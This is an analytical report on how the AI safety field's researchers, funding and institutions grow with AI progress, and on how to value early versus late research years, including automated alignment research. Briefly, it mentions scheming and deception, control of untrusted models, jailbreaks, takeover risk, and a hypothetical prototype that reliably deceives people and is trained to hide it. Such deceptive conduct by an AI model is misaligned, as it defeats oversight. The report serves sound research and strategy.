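Counts of conference papers include those people's work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Papers counted as safety work if they were about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. There were 34 such papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

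The conferences grew only about threefold between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 1.5% by 2023, then to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The share on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. So general growth in publishing, or in worry about AI, doesn't fully explain the rise in safety papers.

The number of papers rose most sharply in 2024, about when research begun after ChatGPT would have reached conferences. This is much stronger evidence than the founding dates that advances in AI capabilities drive the field's growth. But the number of papers was already growing by about 68% a year between 2020 and 2023, so ChatGPT sped up an existing rise.

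The subjects of the papers suggest one reason. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers, and capable language models gave researchers much more to work on in all three areas. A field can gain researchers this way without anyone recruiting them. In the same set, Silva found only 28 papers in six years on topics closer to the dangers of transformative AI, namely controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. If only that work counts as preparation, there was little growth driven by more capable models at these conferences, though safety organisations also publish a good deal outside them.

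*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at the leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which is growth of about 26% a year. The technical safety headcount grew no faster, at 21% a year since 2010. We would expect this if safety organisations had taken a steady share of a growing number of AI researchers, although two fields can grow at similar rates for unrelated reasons.

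### How fast newcomers can become researchers

The safety field can grow with AI itself even if people who become interested in AI safety need a fixed amount of time to train. If everyone needs two years of training and AI becomes impressive a year sooner, people start training a year sooner and finish a year sooner. From two years after the speed-up, each stage of AI has as many trained researchers as it would have had otherwise. The delay does harm if the speed-up comes so late that newcomers cannot finish training before transformative AI arrives, or if AI goes through its last stages faster than it otherwise would have.

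A limit on how many people can train at once is more serious. If each mentor can take two newcomers a year, and newcomers need five years to become mentors, a burst of interest mostly lengthens the queue for training. The field then grows only as fast as it produces mentors, however impressive AI becomes.

Training for AI safety work can be short. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, ran an initial programme of 12 weeks in summer 2026, and many fellows stay on for another six months. It has taken 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. That would be roughly 350 people, which is large compared with the 1,100 counted across the whole field in 2025, though some of them would have joined the field without MATS.

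Applications to MATS have grown much faster than places. The programme had 461 applicants for 60 places in summer 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online aggregator. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. The acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. AI progress probably contributed to this interest, but much of the interest did not lead to more trained researchers.

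It's less clear that a shortage of mentors limits the numbers. MATS accepted everyone who offered to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of them for winter 2026. It could have run a larger programme if it had lowered its standards for mentors and found the money and staff. A review of hiring across the field in spring 2026 described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors once they have jobs. It also noted that some fellowships had not filled all their places. A low acceptance rate for mentors therefore reflects a choice about quality as well as a limit on capacity.

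Capacity can also respond to demand. MATS (2026) added its first autumn cohort as it moved to three fellowships a year. But starting new programmes takes people with unusual skills. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives these people too little status, which pushes them away and slows the growth of research organisations. The author, who founded such an organisation, admits that much of this is opinion with little evidence.

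MATS shows how the two kinds of growth can depend on each other. It began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so it was ready to take some of the people who became interested afterwards. If ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they would have applied to a programme that was only just starting. More visible AI can attract applicants sooner without creating places for them any sooner, so the field would have caught up only in part, as in the half-and-half case.

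### Safety teams inside laboratories

An AI company can avoid some of these limits because it has money and can move engineers into safety work. Its safety team should then grow as its models become more capable and bring in more revenue. This is hard to check from public figures. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

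OpenAI had about 200 safety staff. Hilton estimated that it had roughly 30 people on alignment and 15 on policy in 2022, so its safety staff may have more than quadrupled in under four years. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only 25 people at OpenAI, 15 technical and 10 in governance. The two recent counts were made within about six months of each other and differ by a factor of eight, so most of the apparent growth since 2022 could come from a change in the definition of safety staff.

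The evidence from published research is similarly uncertain. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of the research output of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and finds that OpenAI's share was rising. But the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, companies may announce safety work more readily than other work, and research output is a poor measure of staff time.

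Differences between companies are more informative than the trend. xAI trains frontier models, but Olson counted two or three people working on safety there. More capable AI lets a company afford a safety team, but whether it hires one depends on its founders and staff, some of whom came to care about safety through early field-building. Safety teams that seem to grow because AI is improving may therefore depend on ideas that took years to spread.

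### Money

Funding has recently grown faster than headcount. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

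The increase extends beyond one funder. The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of them are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

Coefficient Giving explains its increase in funding partly by AI progress. The head of its AI grantmaking writes that they had come to expect shorter timelines because of rapid gains in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and the revenue of AI companies. If AI had reached the same point a year sooner, this money would probably have come sooner too.

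The other reason given is that growth takes calendar time. Coefficient Giving expects more donors and wants organisations to be ready for them, because "organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". It considers money received now more useful than money received in two years. It also says staff time is the main limit on its own work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of this spending is held up because there are very few advisers. Recruiters have reason to stress the shortage, but the post's account agrees with Coefficient Giving's own.

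Some of these delays shrink when people are in a hurry. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation about it. Epoch AI, which it also funds, is roughly tripling its capacity. But urgency can shorten a grant decision much more than the years a researcher needs to become a good supervisor, so when funding rises suddenly, useful work probably can't grow as fast.

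Other donors did not respond to ChatGPT so quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, organised $33 million in grants in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. AI improved a great deal over those three years, but the fund's giving hardly changed. Its total rose to $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, joined Tallinn. When giving depends on a few rich people, its growth can follow their decisions more closely than either the calendar or the state of AI.

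### Governments and public concern

Governments provide the clearest case of growth that depended on AI progress. The oldest government bodies in the 2025 headcount date from 2023, when Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes. The European AI Office followed in 2024. Together the three have 135 people in the headcount, about an eighth of the field. Governments had set up nothing comparable in the two decades after MIRI's founding.

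Public concern also seems to depend on AI that people can see. *AI safety undervalues founders* notes that polls show growing worry about AI safety. It also describes an unlikely alliance, including the Trump ally Steve Bannon and child-safety campaigners, against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. A more capable model that stayed inside a laboratory would not have moved these people, so speeding up AI brings public concern forward only if it leads to products that the public encounters.

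Governments also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and these changes depend entirely on calendar time. Christiano encountered a view at OpenAI that the harm from losing time depended mostly on trends such as whether institutions were becoming more or less competent and how the rivalry with China was developing. An early speed-up is a disadvantage if institutions are improving, because transformative AI arrives before they have improved as much, but an advantage if they are getting worse.

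Even when AI prompts a response, the response takes time, because a new institute has to hire and legislators have to agree on a law. An early speed-up does not necessarily leave less time for this. If a discovery in 2016 had brought ChatGPT forward by a year and left the later pace of AI unchanged, governments would have started a year sooner and had just as long between ChatGPT and transformative AI. A speed-up that begins in 2026 cannot make them start sooner, so if it brings transformative AI forward by a year, they have a year less to act.

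## How much more the final years are worth than the early ones

So far this report has counted every researcher-year equally. But a year of work by the same hundred people could be worth more or less depending on whether they do it in 2012, in 2023, or in the last year before transformative AI. Many writers on the subject expect the last year to be worth the most. They disagree about how much more, and some think that for the most important research it makes no difference whether a year comes early or late.

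### Why a late year may be worth more

In *Slowing AI*, a 2023 series of posts, Zach Stein-Perlman lists ways the period just before developers deploy the critical models will differ from earlier years. Researchers will have more powerful models to study. They will also know more about what the dangerous systems will look like, so they can choose better problems to work on. Governments and companies will be more aware of the risk, and some will be trying to act on it.

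At that point, a developer can also spend the extra resources needed to make the system safe, known as the alignment tax. Developers can use an extra month with the finished model to test and correct it directly, which they could not do ten years earlier, when the model did not exist.

Some of the differences on the list make the final years less useful. More people will be trying to influence AI, so each may achieve less, and the world may be changing so quickly that plans go out of date. Many of the advantages depend on people realising that transformative AI is close. A government that thinks AGI is twenty years away will not pay more attention because it is actually one year away. Stein-Perlman concluded that crunch time is broadly more valuable than the time before it, but that how much more is unclear even for a particular goal.

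Past research offers some support for the first reason, that better systems teach researchers more. A LessWrong commenter gave an example from interpretability. People can make little sense of the features that a small image-recognition network learns from a simple dataset of handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those that a much deeper network learns from a large collection of photographs. Someone who had only the small network to study might have decided the approach was hopeless.

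Weak systems therefore limit what researchers can learn, but a small field may not reach that limit. Another commenter thought alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, but that the field was still very far from running out of useful work on the systems it had.

In a November 2022 post urging more alignment researchers to work on delaying AGI, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez gave six reasons for valuing an extra year at the end. The whole field gets another year, and it is at its largest by then. People understand the alignment problem better, and research that has to proceed step by step gets more time. AI assistants can help, and researchers know which designs and training methods they have to make safe. A general slowdown, such as one caused by companies publishing less, would bring the first four benefits but not the last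 two, because it would not add a year with systems close to AGI.

If the number of researchers is fixed, only three of these reasons make a late year better than an early one: better understanding, AI assistance and knowledge of the design. An extra year gives everyone more time for step-by-step research whenever it comes. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research with AI assistants might plausibly be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022, but that figure depends mainly on what the assistants can do.

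Better understanding also comes partly from earlier work. If a speed-up eliminates an early year, people lose what they would have learned in that year, which makes every later year worth slightly less. Comparing early and late years as if they were independent therefore undervalues the early ones.

### When regained time makes up for lost time

In his 2023 exchange with Conjecture, Christiano estimated that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, although he expected the average difference to be smaller. He also thought a year in 2023 was worth much more than a year in "the old days".

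Together with his estimate that half of an early speed-up comes back later, this gives a simple test. Let P be the value of a year now and L the value of a year near the end. Then

net effect = (years regained × L) − (years lost × P)

If the world loses one year now and regains half a year later, the net effect is 0.5L − P, where L is the value of a late year and P is the value of a present one. The world loses the equivalent of half a present year if late years are worth the same as present ones, breaks even if they are worth twice as much (Christiano's example), and gains the equivalent of four present years if they are worth ten times as much.

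The break-even ratio is the time lost divided by the time regained. If only a quarter of a lost year is regained, late years must be worth four times as much as present ones before the speed-up does no harm, or ten times as much if only a tenth is regained.

The result also depends on how the speed-up affects the later pace of AI. In the earlier example with ten doublings, we can count the last three doublings as late time and everything before them as present time. The three kinds of speed-up then have these net effects, measured in present years.

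| Speed-up | Change in early time | Change in late time | Late year worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, half repaid | −12 months | +6 months | −0.5 | 0 | +4 |
| Single jump | −12 months | None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lasting rise in pace | −7.5 months | −4.5 months | −1 | −1.4 | −4.4 |

The high value of the final years supports an early speed-up only if the speed-up adds back some time near the end. If it instead makes AI progress permanently faster, the damage is greater the more the final years are worth relative to the early ones. So people who defend early acceleration because late years matter most also have to show that it lengthens the final period.

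The formula also leaves out any effect on the size of the field. In the half-repaid case, the last three doublings take three and a half years, which are worth 35 present years if the ratio is ten. If the speed-up also left the field a tenth smaller throughout that time, the loss would be worth 3.5 present years, and the net gain would fall from 4 to 0.5.

Christiano concluded that faster progress had probably been good for the world until about the time of GPT-3, and bad since then. He thought the world would probably be better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further scaling would have been slower because of payback. People would have had more time to respond to the risk and done more good safety research. Conjecture agreed there had been a turning point, but placed it nearer GPT-2.

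Under the formula, a speed-up could be good in 2010 but bad in 2023, even if the same share of the lost time came back later. Suppose a year in 2023 was worth five years from around 2010, and a year near the end is worth 1.5 years from 2023, or 7.5 of the early ones. If each speed-up loses one year and half a year comes back near the end, the one in 2010 gains 2.75 early years overall, while the one in 2023 loses a quarter of a 2023 year.

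These numbers are invented, and Christiano did not derive his factor of ten from data either. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide he had been wrong about 2023. Really good safety work might turn out to have started only when researchers had systems that let them study the dangers directly. If so, faster progress in 2023 would have been beneficial too.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

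In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI objected to an argument he often heard from researchers, that their work advanced AI capabilities but was good overall because it advanced alignment more. He used a simplified model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that can also run in parallel, but each takes at least 25 years, however many people help.

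If AGI is 26 years away, the research has one year to spare. A speed-up of two years leaves only 24, so the four long pieces remain unfinished and the AGI is not aligned, even if the speed-up allows all 900 person-years of the other research to be done. Losing the two years from the start has the same effect as losing them from the end, because the long pieces need serial time, which is calendar time for work whose steps must follow one another.

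For serial work, L equals P in the formula, so half a year regained near the end makes up for only half a year lost earlier. In the model, this work needs only four people, so a year in which few people worked on safety could be worth as much as a year in which thousands did, if the few worked on the right problems.

Losing two years makes the serial work finish too late because the example has only one year to spare. If AGI were 40 years away, the work would still be finished in time, and if AGI were 20 years away, it would be too late even without the loss. In reality, nobody knows how long the serial work takes. Suppose it is equally likely to take any length of time between 10 and 40 years, and AGI will arrive somewhere in that range. Each year of acceleration then lowers the chance of finishing in time by one in thirty, or about 3.3 percentage points, whether the speedup comes early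 or late.

Soares thought research was easier to do in parallel the closer it came to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. He thought it was more serial when it depended on finding the right concepts, as with Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thought needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. Sometimes a field also has to train a new generation in a flawed framework before anyone can see past it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years at the end will probably not be enough, however large the field has become. Soares expected a handful of years, with luck, after the first rudimentary AGI.

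He has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". Four times as many skilled researchers would not finish the job in a quarter of the time, because capable newcomers tend to pursue their own directions and do little to speed up existing work. If he is right, a late year with a very large field is worth less than you would expect from its headcount.

One reader restated the argument with three stages that have to happen in order, each taking at least five years because adding people eventually stops helping. If a project shortens the current stage from eight years to seven but also brings AGI forward from 16 years away to 14, it does more harm than good, because the three stages need at least 15 years. The reader thought better tools, research assistants and AI could shorten a stage, but some minimum would remain. How much an early year matters then depends on how long that minimum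 is.

Other readers questioned whether alignment is so serial. One pointed out that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering is much more parallel, as rapid wartime advances show. A defender of Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers could help only after someone had found the basic framework.

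Another reader doubted that a comprehensive theory is necessary. Practical methods that work on systems about as capable as people might be enough if AI then takes years to far exceed human ability and people can improve the methods along the way. In that case, much of the useful work would happen late, and losing an early year would do less harm than in Soares's model. If that progress takes only months, people would have little time to improve the methods, and the lack of a theory would matter more.

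Some serial work may also be impossible without strong models. Interpretability researchers may have to find a good way to interpret one kind of network before they know what to study next, and the next step may need a more capable network. An early year then contributes nothing to it. The reader who raised this thought people should ask at which level of capability researchers learn the most for the serial time they use. Soares has good reason to count early and late years equally if conceptual work can begin without advanced systems, but Christiano's much lower value for early years is more plausible if most of that work has to wait for them.

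### The time between understanding AGI and superintelligence

One commenter on Soares's argument wanted it to include numbers. The commenter thought a key variable was the time between when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and when strong superintelligence arrives, and suggested that each doubling of that time might be worth around 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future.

Because the value depends on doublings of the period's length, extra time is worth more when the period is short. Adding half a year to a two-year period would be worth about 0.16 to 0.32% of the future, while adding it to an eight-year period would be worth about 0.04 to 0.09%. An early jump before anyone understands the basic shape of AGI makes the period start and end earlier without changing its length. The commenter thought developers could lengthen the period by keeping their systems close to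 the limit of what is technically possible.

Others disputed this. One asked why research by safety-conscious people would bring forward the start of the period more than its end. Another expected people to build superintelligence before they understood it, perhaps through a process like evolution, so there would be no such period to extend. A third suggested that the period had already begun, because AGI might be just a very large language model trained with human feedback. If so, any lasting speed-up since the period began has shortened it.

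### The limits of endgame safety

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, accepts that some safety work has to wait until the last moment. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code for dangerous bugs before the code exists. But he rejects two conclusions that people draw from this.

The first is that the world should reach the endgame quickly so that this work can begin. Byrnes replied that bringing the endgame forward by some number of years is like making all the alignment and strategy researchers hibernate for that long, because the endgame will come anyway and they could be doing something useful until then.

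A commenter objected that hardly anyone believes the argument in this form. Byrnes then added a more sensible version, which uses the hardware overhang to argue that an earlier endgame would also be slower. He considered this version fragile because it depends on guessing which obstacles to AGI will be overcome last, and he doubted that compute would be among them.

Hibernation describes the single jump well, and it shows that this kind of speed-up loses research. How much is lost depends on what the researchers would have achieved. The loss is small if most early work was worth a tenth of later work, and large if some of it needed every available year.

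The second conclusion is that people should move resources from present research to research in the endgame, when they will know more. Byrnes agreed that later researchers would know more about how AGI works and would probably have test results from early versions. But they would also be in a great hurry, because someone less careful would probably deploy AGI if they did not do so soon.

Many things that AI safety might require take years. People have to work out new concepts and then convince others, and Byrnes noted that some ideas in science, such as evolution and plate tectonics, became accepted only as their opponents died. Engineers need time to design and debug any complex tools that safety requires. An organisation that hires very quickly has to take people with less relevant knowledge and then train them.

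Researchers might be unable to fix a dangerous system even when they can study it. They might find a prototype that reliably deceives people, then train it in a way that only makes the deception harder to detect. They might also find that the whole approach is wrong and have no time to start again.

Some safety findings are useful only if they come early. Byrnes argued that such findings can influence which approach to AGI developers choose, but that once one approach is well known and nearly complete, others will struggle to catch up. If Conjecture is right that the reliance on large language models was a historical accident, the years before GPT-2 offered a chance to influence that choice that later research could not replace. But few people could have used that chance, and it is unclear whether they knew enough to choose a safer approach.

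Most of Byrnes's other objections concern how short the endgame will be. An extra six months then would give people more time to build tools, train new staff and test a proposed solution. His argument is therefore a good reason not to leave everything until the end, but also a reason to value late time highly if an earlier speed-up does add to it.

### Which work loses value when people do it early

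In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that direct research on a particular threat to humanity's future is usually worth more later, because people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade making a certain kind of AI safer might learn afterwards that another part of AI, or policy, mattered more. Mainstream researchers might have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

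Christiano's estimate for most safety work was similar, but his reasons only partly overlapped with Ord's. Ord's main concern was that early researchers would choose the wrong problem, and Christiano's was that they had no systems in which to study the danger. A field with excellent foresight could choose the right problem but would still lack those systems.

Ord thought three other kinds of work were worth more when done early. The first is course setting, which means finding out whether the field is moving in the wrong direction. An early correction affects everything that follows. The second is lasting improvement in people and organisations, such as education, because they have longer to use it. The third is growth. An hour spent building a movement early could lead to a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast might collapse or lose its original values. Ord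 thought it quite plausible that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value.

He also recognised that some research has to be done in stages and so should start early, but he was less sure of this reason than of the others. Examples from business suggested that people needed to start at most a couple of years ahead, far less than the 25 years in Soares's model. Neither figure comes from the history of alignment research.

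Much of the effort in early field-building went into recruitment and working out what the problem was. By Ord's reasoning, those years were worth more than their direct research suggests. But the example in which the field grew with calendar time already includes the loss of future researchers, so adding the full value of early recruitment would count the same people twice. Early research can also be hard to separate from recruitment. Ord pointed out that some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is credible, to give the subject academic standing, or to keep a movement going.

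Direct work can also be highly valuable early because few people are doing it. Ord wrote in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes this work more valuable now. This mainly concerns what one additional person can contribute. When acceleration eliminates a year, the world loses the whole field's work for that year, so the total matters more than what the last person to join contributed.

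The first researchers in a neglected field can take the best problems, though, so the field's total output grows more slowly than its headcount. If output grew with the square root of headcount, for example, a late field with 100 times as many people as the early one would produce only ten times as much.

Ord also defended projects that take a long time to have an effect, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five. A book is therefore worth about 80% of what it would be worth with no risk of being too late. If acceleration raised that chance to two in five, the book would be worth only 60%. He guessed that if a person's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is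 still the best about half the time after considering them.

### What changes if AI arrives sooner

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Comparing these scenarios is different from comparing early and late years in a single history, but it helps show which work loses value when AI arrives sooner. Recruiting school and university students is much less valuable if there are only two years left. Supporting junior politicians, who need time to reach influential offices, and developing AI safety work in China are also more valuable if AI arrives later. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

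Forethought thinks people who know the subject well and can start immediately probably have the most influence on reducing the risk of an AI takeover if AI arrives early. Donors probably have more influence if it arrives around 2035, because organisations would have had time to become able to use more money. So speeding up AI can reduce the value of the field's money more than that of its most experienced researchers.

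The comparison also depends on how good the future will be if people avoid a takeover, which the break-even formula leaves out. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a few people then seize power, or if a war or pandemic does lasting damage. Two people at Forethought separately estimated the chance of avoiding each of these failures and multiplied the chances together. By their estimates, the future is worth about 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

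The 2035 scenario was also worth about 55 to 90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian countries such as China were likely to have more influence by 2045. The main disadvantage of the 2027 scenario was a greater risk that a very small group would take power. On these figures, bringing AI forward from 2035 to 2027 would make the future worse even if takeover risk stayed the same, while bringing it forward from 2045 to 2035 would make it better.

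Forethought put little weight on the exact numbers, and wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest scenario highest. It was more confident that takeover becomes less likely when AI takes longer to arrive, because society has more time to learn about the risk and spend money on reducing it. It therefore tentatively advised people trying to improve futures in which takeover is avoided to focus on scenarios around 2045.

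## What changes when AI systems do alignment research

Larsen and colleagues judged one of the final years before transformative AI to be worth five to ten times as much as 2022, but they were thinking of AI that assists researchers. AI systems that did the research themselves could widen the gap much further, because a company could run as many copies of them as its chips allow.

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work of making AI safe, would probably begin only shortly before transformative AI. A system that does alignment research well can probably also do much of the research that leads to more capable AI. AI systems would then do a huge amount of alignment work in a short time, and the length of that time could matter more than all the years before it.

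### An example with 50,000 AI researchers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on alignment for ten years. Then, for the last six months before transformative AI, AI systems do the work of 50,000 researchers, while the people direct and check them. The people do 10,000 researcher-years in ten years, and the AIs do 25,000 in six months. About 71% of the alignment research takes place in the last 5% of the time.

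Shortening the last stretch by a month loses about 4,200 researcher-years, more than four times the 1,000 that the human field would do in a year of the period before it. The AIs could do those 1,000 researcher-years of work in a little over a week.

The harm from an early speed-up therefore depends almost entirely on how it affects the last six months. In each of these cases, something at the start of the ten years makes transformative AI arrive about a year sooner.

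| Speed-up | Change in human work | Change in AI work | Net change in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump, last stretch unchanged | −1,000 | None | −1,000 |
| Lasting rise in pace | −950 | −2,400 | −3,300 |
| Jump, last stretch a week longer | −1,000 | +1,000 | About 0 |
| Jump, last stretch a month longer | −1,000 | +4,200 | +3,200 |

A lasting rise in pace shortens the last stretch by only 17 days, but those days account for most of the loss. An early jump does no harm by this measure if an offsetting delay later makes the last stretch just a week longer. Christiano's half-year of delay would be far more than enough, provided some of it came after AIs had begun to do alignment research. If it all came before then, it would restore only 500 researcher-years.

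### How many researchers a year is worth

The same example shows how many extra researchers would make up for lost time. That number is the work lost divided by the number of years they have to replace it.

Losing one of the ten years of human research removes 1,000 researcher-years. Making them up over the other nine takes about 110 extra people, an 11% increase in the field. Making up for one lost month of automated research takes about 420 extra people for all ten years. An extra year of automated research would add as much research as 5,000 extra people working for ten years, who would make the field six times as large.

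Someone who recruits 100 people at the start adds 1,000 researcher-years. That would justify a speed-up that shortened the human period by a year, but not one that shortened the final period by much more than a week.

This calculation treats every researcher-year as equally valuable, although research usually gets harder as the easy results run out. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested assuming that each doubling of total quality-adjusted research reduces risk by the same proportion. Losing an early year lowers the total from 35,000 researcher-years to 34,000, or by 0.04 doublings. Losing a month of automated research lowers it by 0.18 doublings. If each doubling reduces the risk by a tenth, the lost year makes catastrophe about 0.4% more likely than it was, and the lost month about 1.9%.

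Losing the month still matters more than four times as much as losing the year, because both losses come off the same total. But automation removes nearly three quarters of the early year's value. If AI never did any research, the total would be 10,000, and losing a year would reduce it by 0.15 doublings.

The exchange rate changes much more if having too many researchers at once makes each one less productive, since they may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same result. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 50,000 do only seven times as much as 1,000, and a month of automated research produces as much as seven months of the human field instead of fifty. The whole six-month final stretch then produces as much as three and a half years of human work. That is still a lot for six months, but losing a few early years would mean losing about as much research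 as losing the entire stretch.

### The same systems also speed up AI

In the example, the last stretch lasts six months regardless of how many AI researchers there are. In reality, many of them would work on making AI more capable, so having more of them would shorten the stretch.

In a simple model, *W* researcher-years of capabilities work remain before AI becomes too dangerous to use in this way. There are *L* AI researchers, and a share *s* of them work on safety. The stretch then lasts *W*/((1 − *s*)*L*) years. Multiplying that by the *sL* researchers who work on safety gives

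safety work done in the last stretch = *W* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

The amount of safety work done before the stretch ends depends on the share of AI researchers working on safety, not on their total number. Twice as many researchers would do safety research twice as fast, but they would also finish the capabilities work in half the time. If *W* is 25,000 and half the AIs work on safety, they do 25,000 researcher-years of safety work before the stretch ends. If a tenth do, they complete about 2,800, and if one in a thousand does, 25.

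The model assumes that capabilities research needs only labour. If it also has to wait for chips or long training runs, extra AI researchers shorten this period by less, and some of their safety work is a real gain. The model is still a reason to distrust any estimate that multiplies a large number of AI researchers by a separately chosen length of time.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that once AI had taken over AI research, progress that might otherwise take ten years or more could happen in a year or two, or even six months. She thought that, by default, the world might have about 12 months between that point and uncontrollable superintelligence. She hoped people would use those months to move AI labour from making AI more capable to protecting against it, including work on alignment,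 computer security and defences against engineered diseases.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety plans that they will rely increasingly on AI to make later AI safe. Cotra thought the most likely way for this to fail was that the companies would not move much of their AI labour to safety. Competitors would be close behind, and none of the companies had said what share of its AI labour would go to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. In the model, a stretch with 25,000 researcher-years of capabilities work would then yield 25 of safety work, less than the 1,000 people would have done in ten days.

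She also doubted that a large company would make such a change suddenly, and wanted the share to rise steadily as AI improved. A law could require it, but inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research, and few regulators have the technical knowledge to judge this.

The plan to use AI for alignment research could also fail if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, because nobody would have time to use it. The useful abilities might also come in the wrong order. Cotra described AIs that are brilliant at making the next AI learn more efficiently but bad at everything else. People would then know that transformative AI was near but get no help from the AIs that were bringing it about. She thought much of alignment research was similar enough to ordinary machine learning to avoid this problem, since AI was already speeding up her friends who did such research.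 It helped her much less with her own work, which included deciding on grants.

Even so, leaving alignment research to people would probably be worse. In a 2025 essay on how automated alignment research might fail, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI makes AI more capable and one in which it makes AI safer. If only the first speeds up, a few slow human researchers have to keep pace with it. He thinks they would probably not have enough time unless developers held back a great deal.

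### What AI researchers had done by 2026

These calculations assume that AI can do alignment research. By 2026, there was evidence that it could do some kinds. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results. Each agent read earlier research, chose a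 training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. It combined the scores so that a method got credit only if it improved every score. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

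The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas covering seven of the faults from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

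The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing how they worked, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how good it is. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and human proposals closed 20%, but 20% is the human average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

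The difference in cost between AI agents and human researchers may matter more than which performed better. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. A laboratory could run an agent for more than 37 hours for the price of one researcher hour, so an agent can be much less productive per hour and still do more for the same money. The $4 does not include the cost of the chips that train the model.

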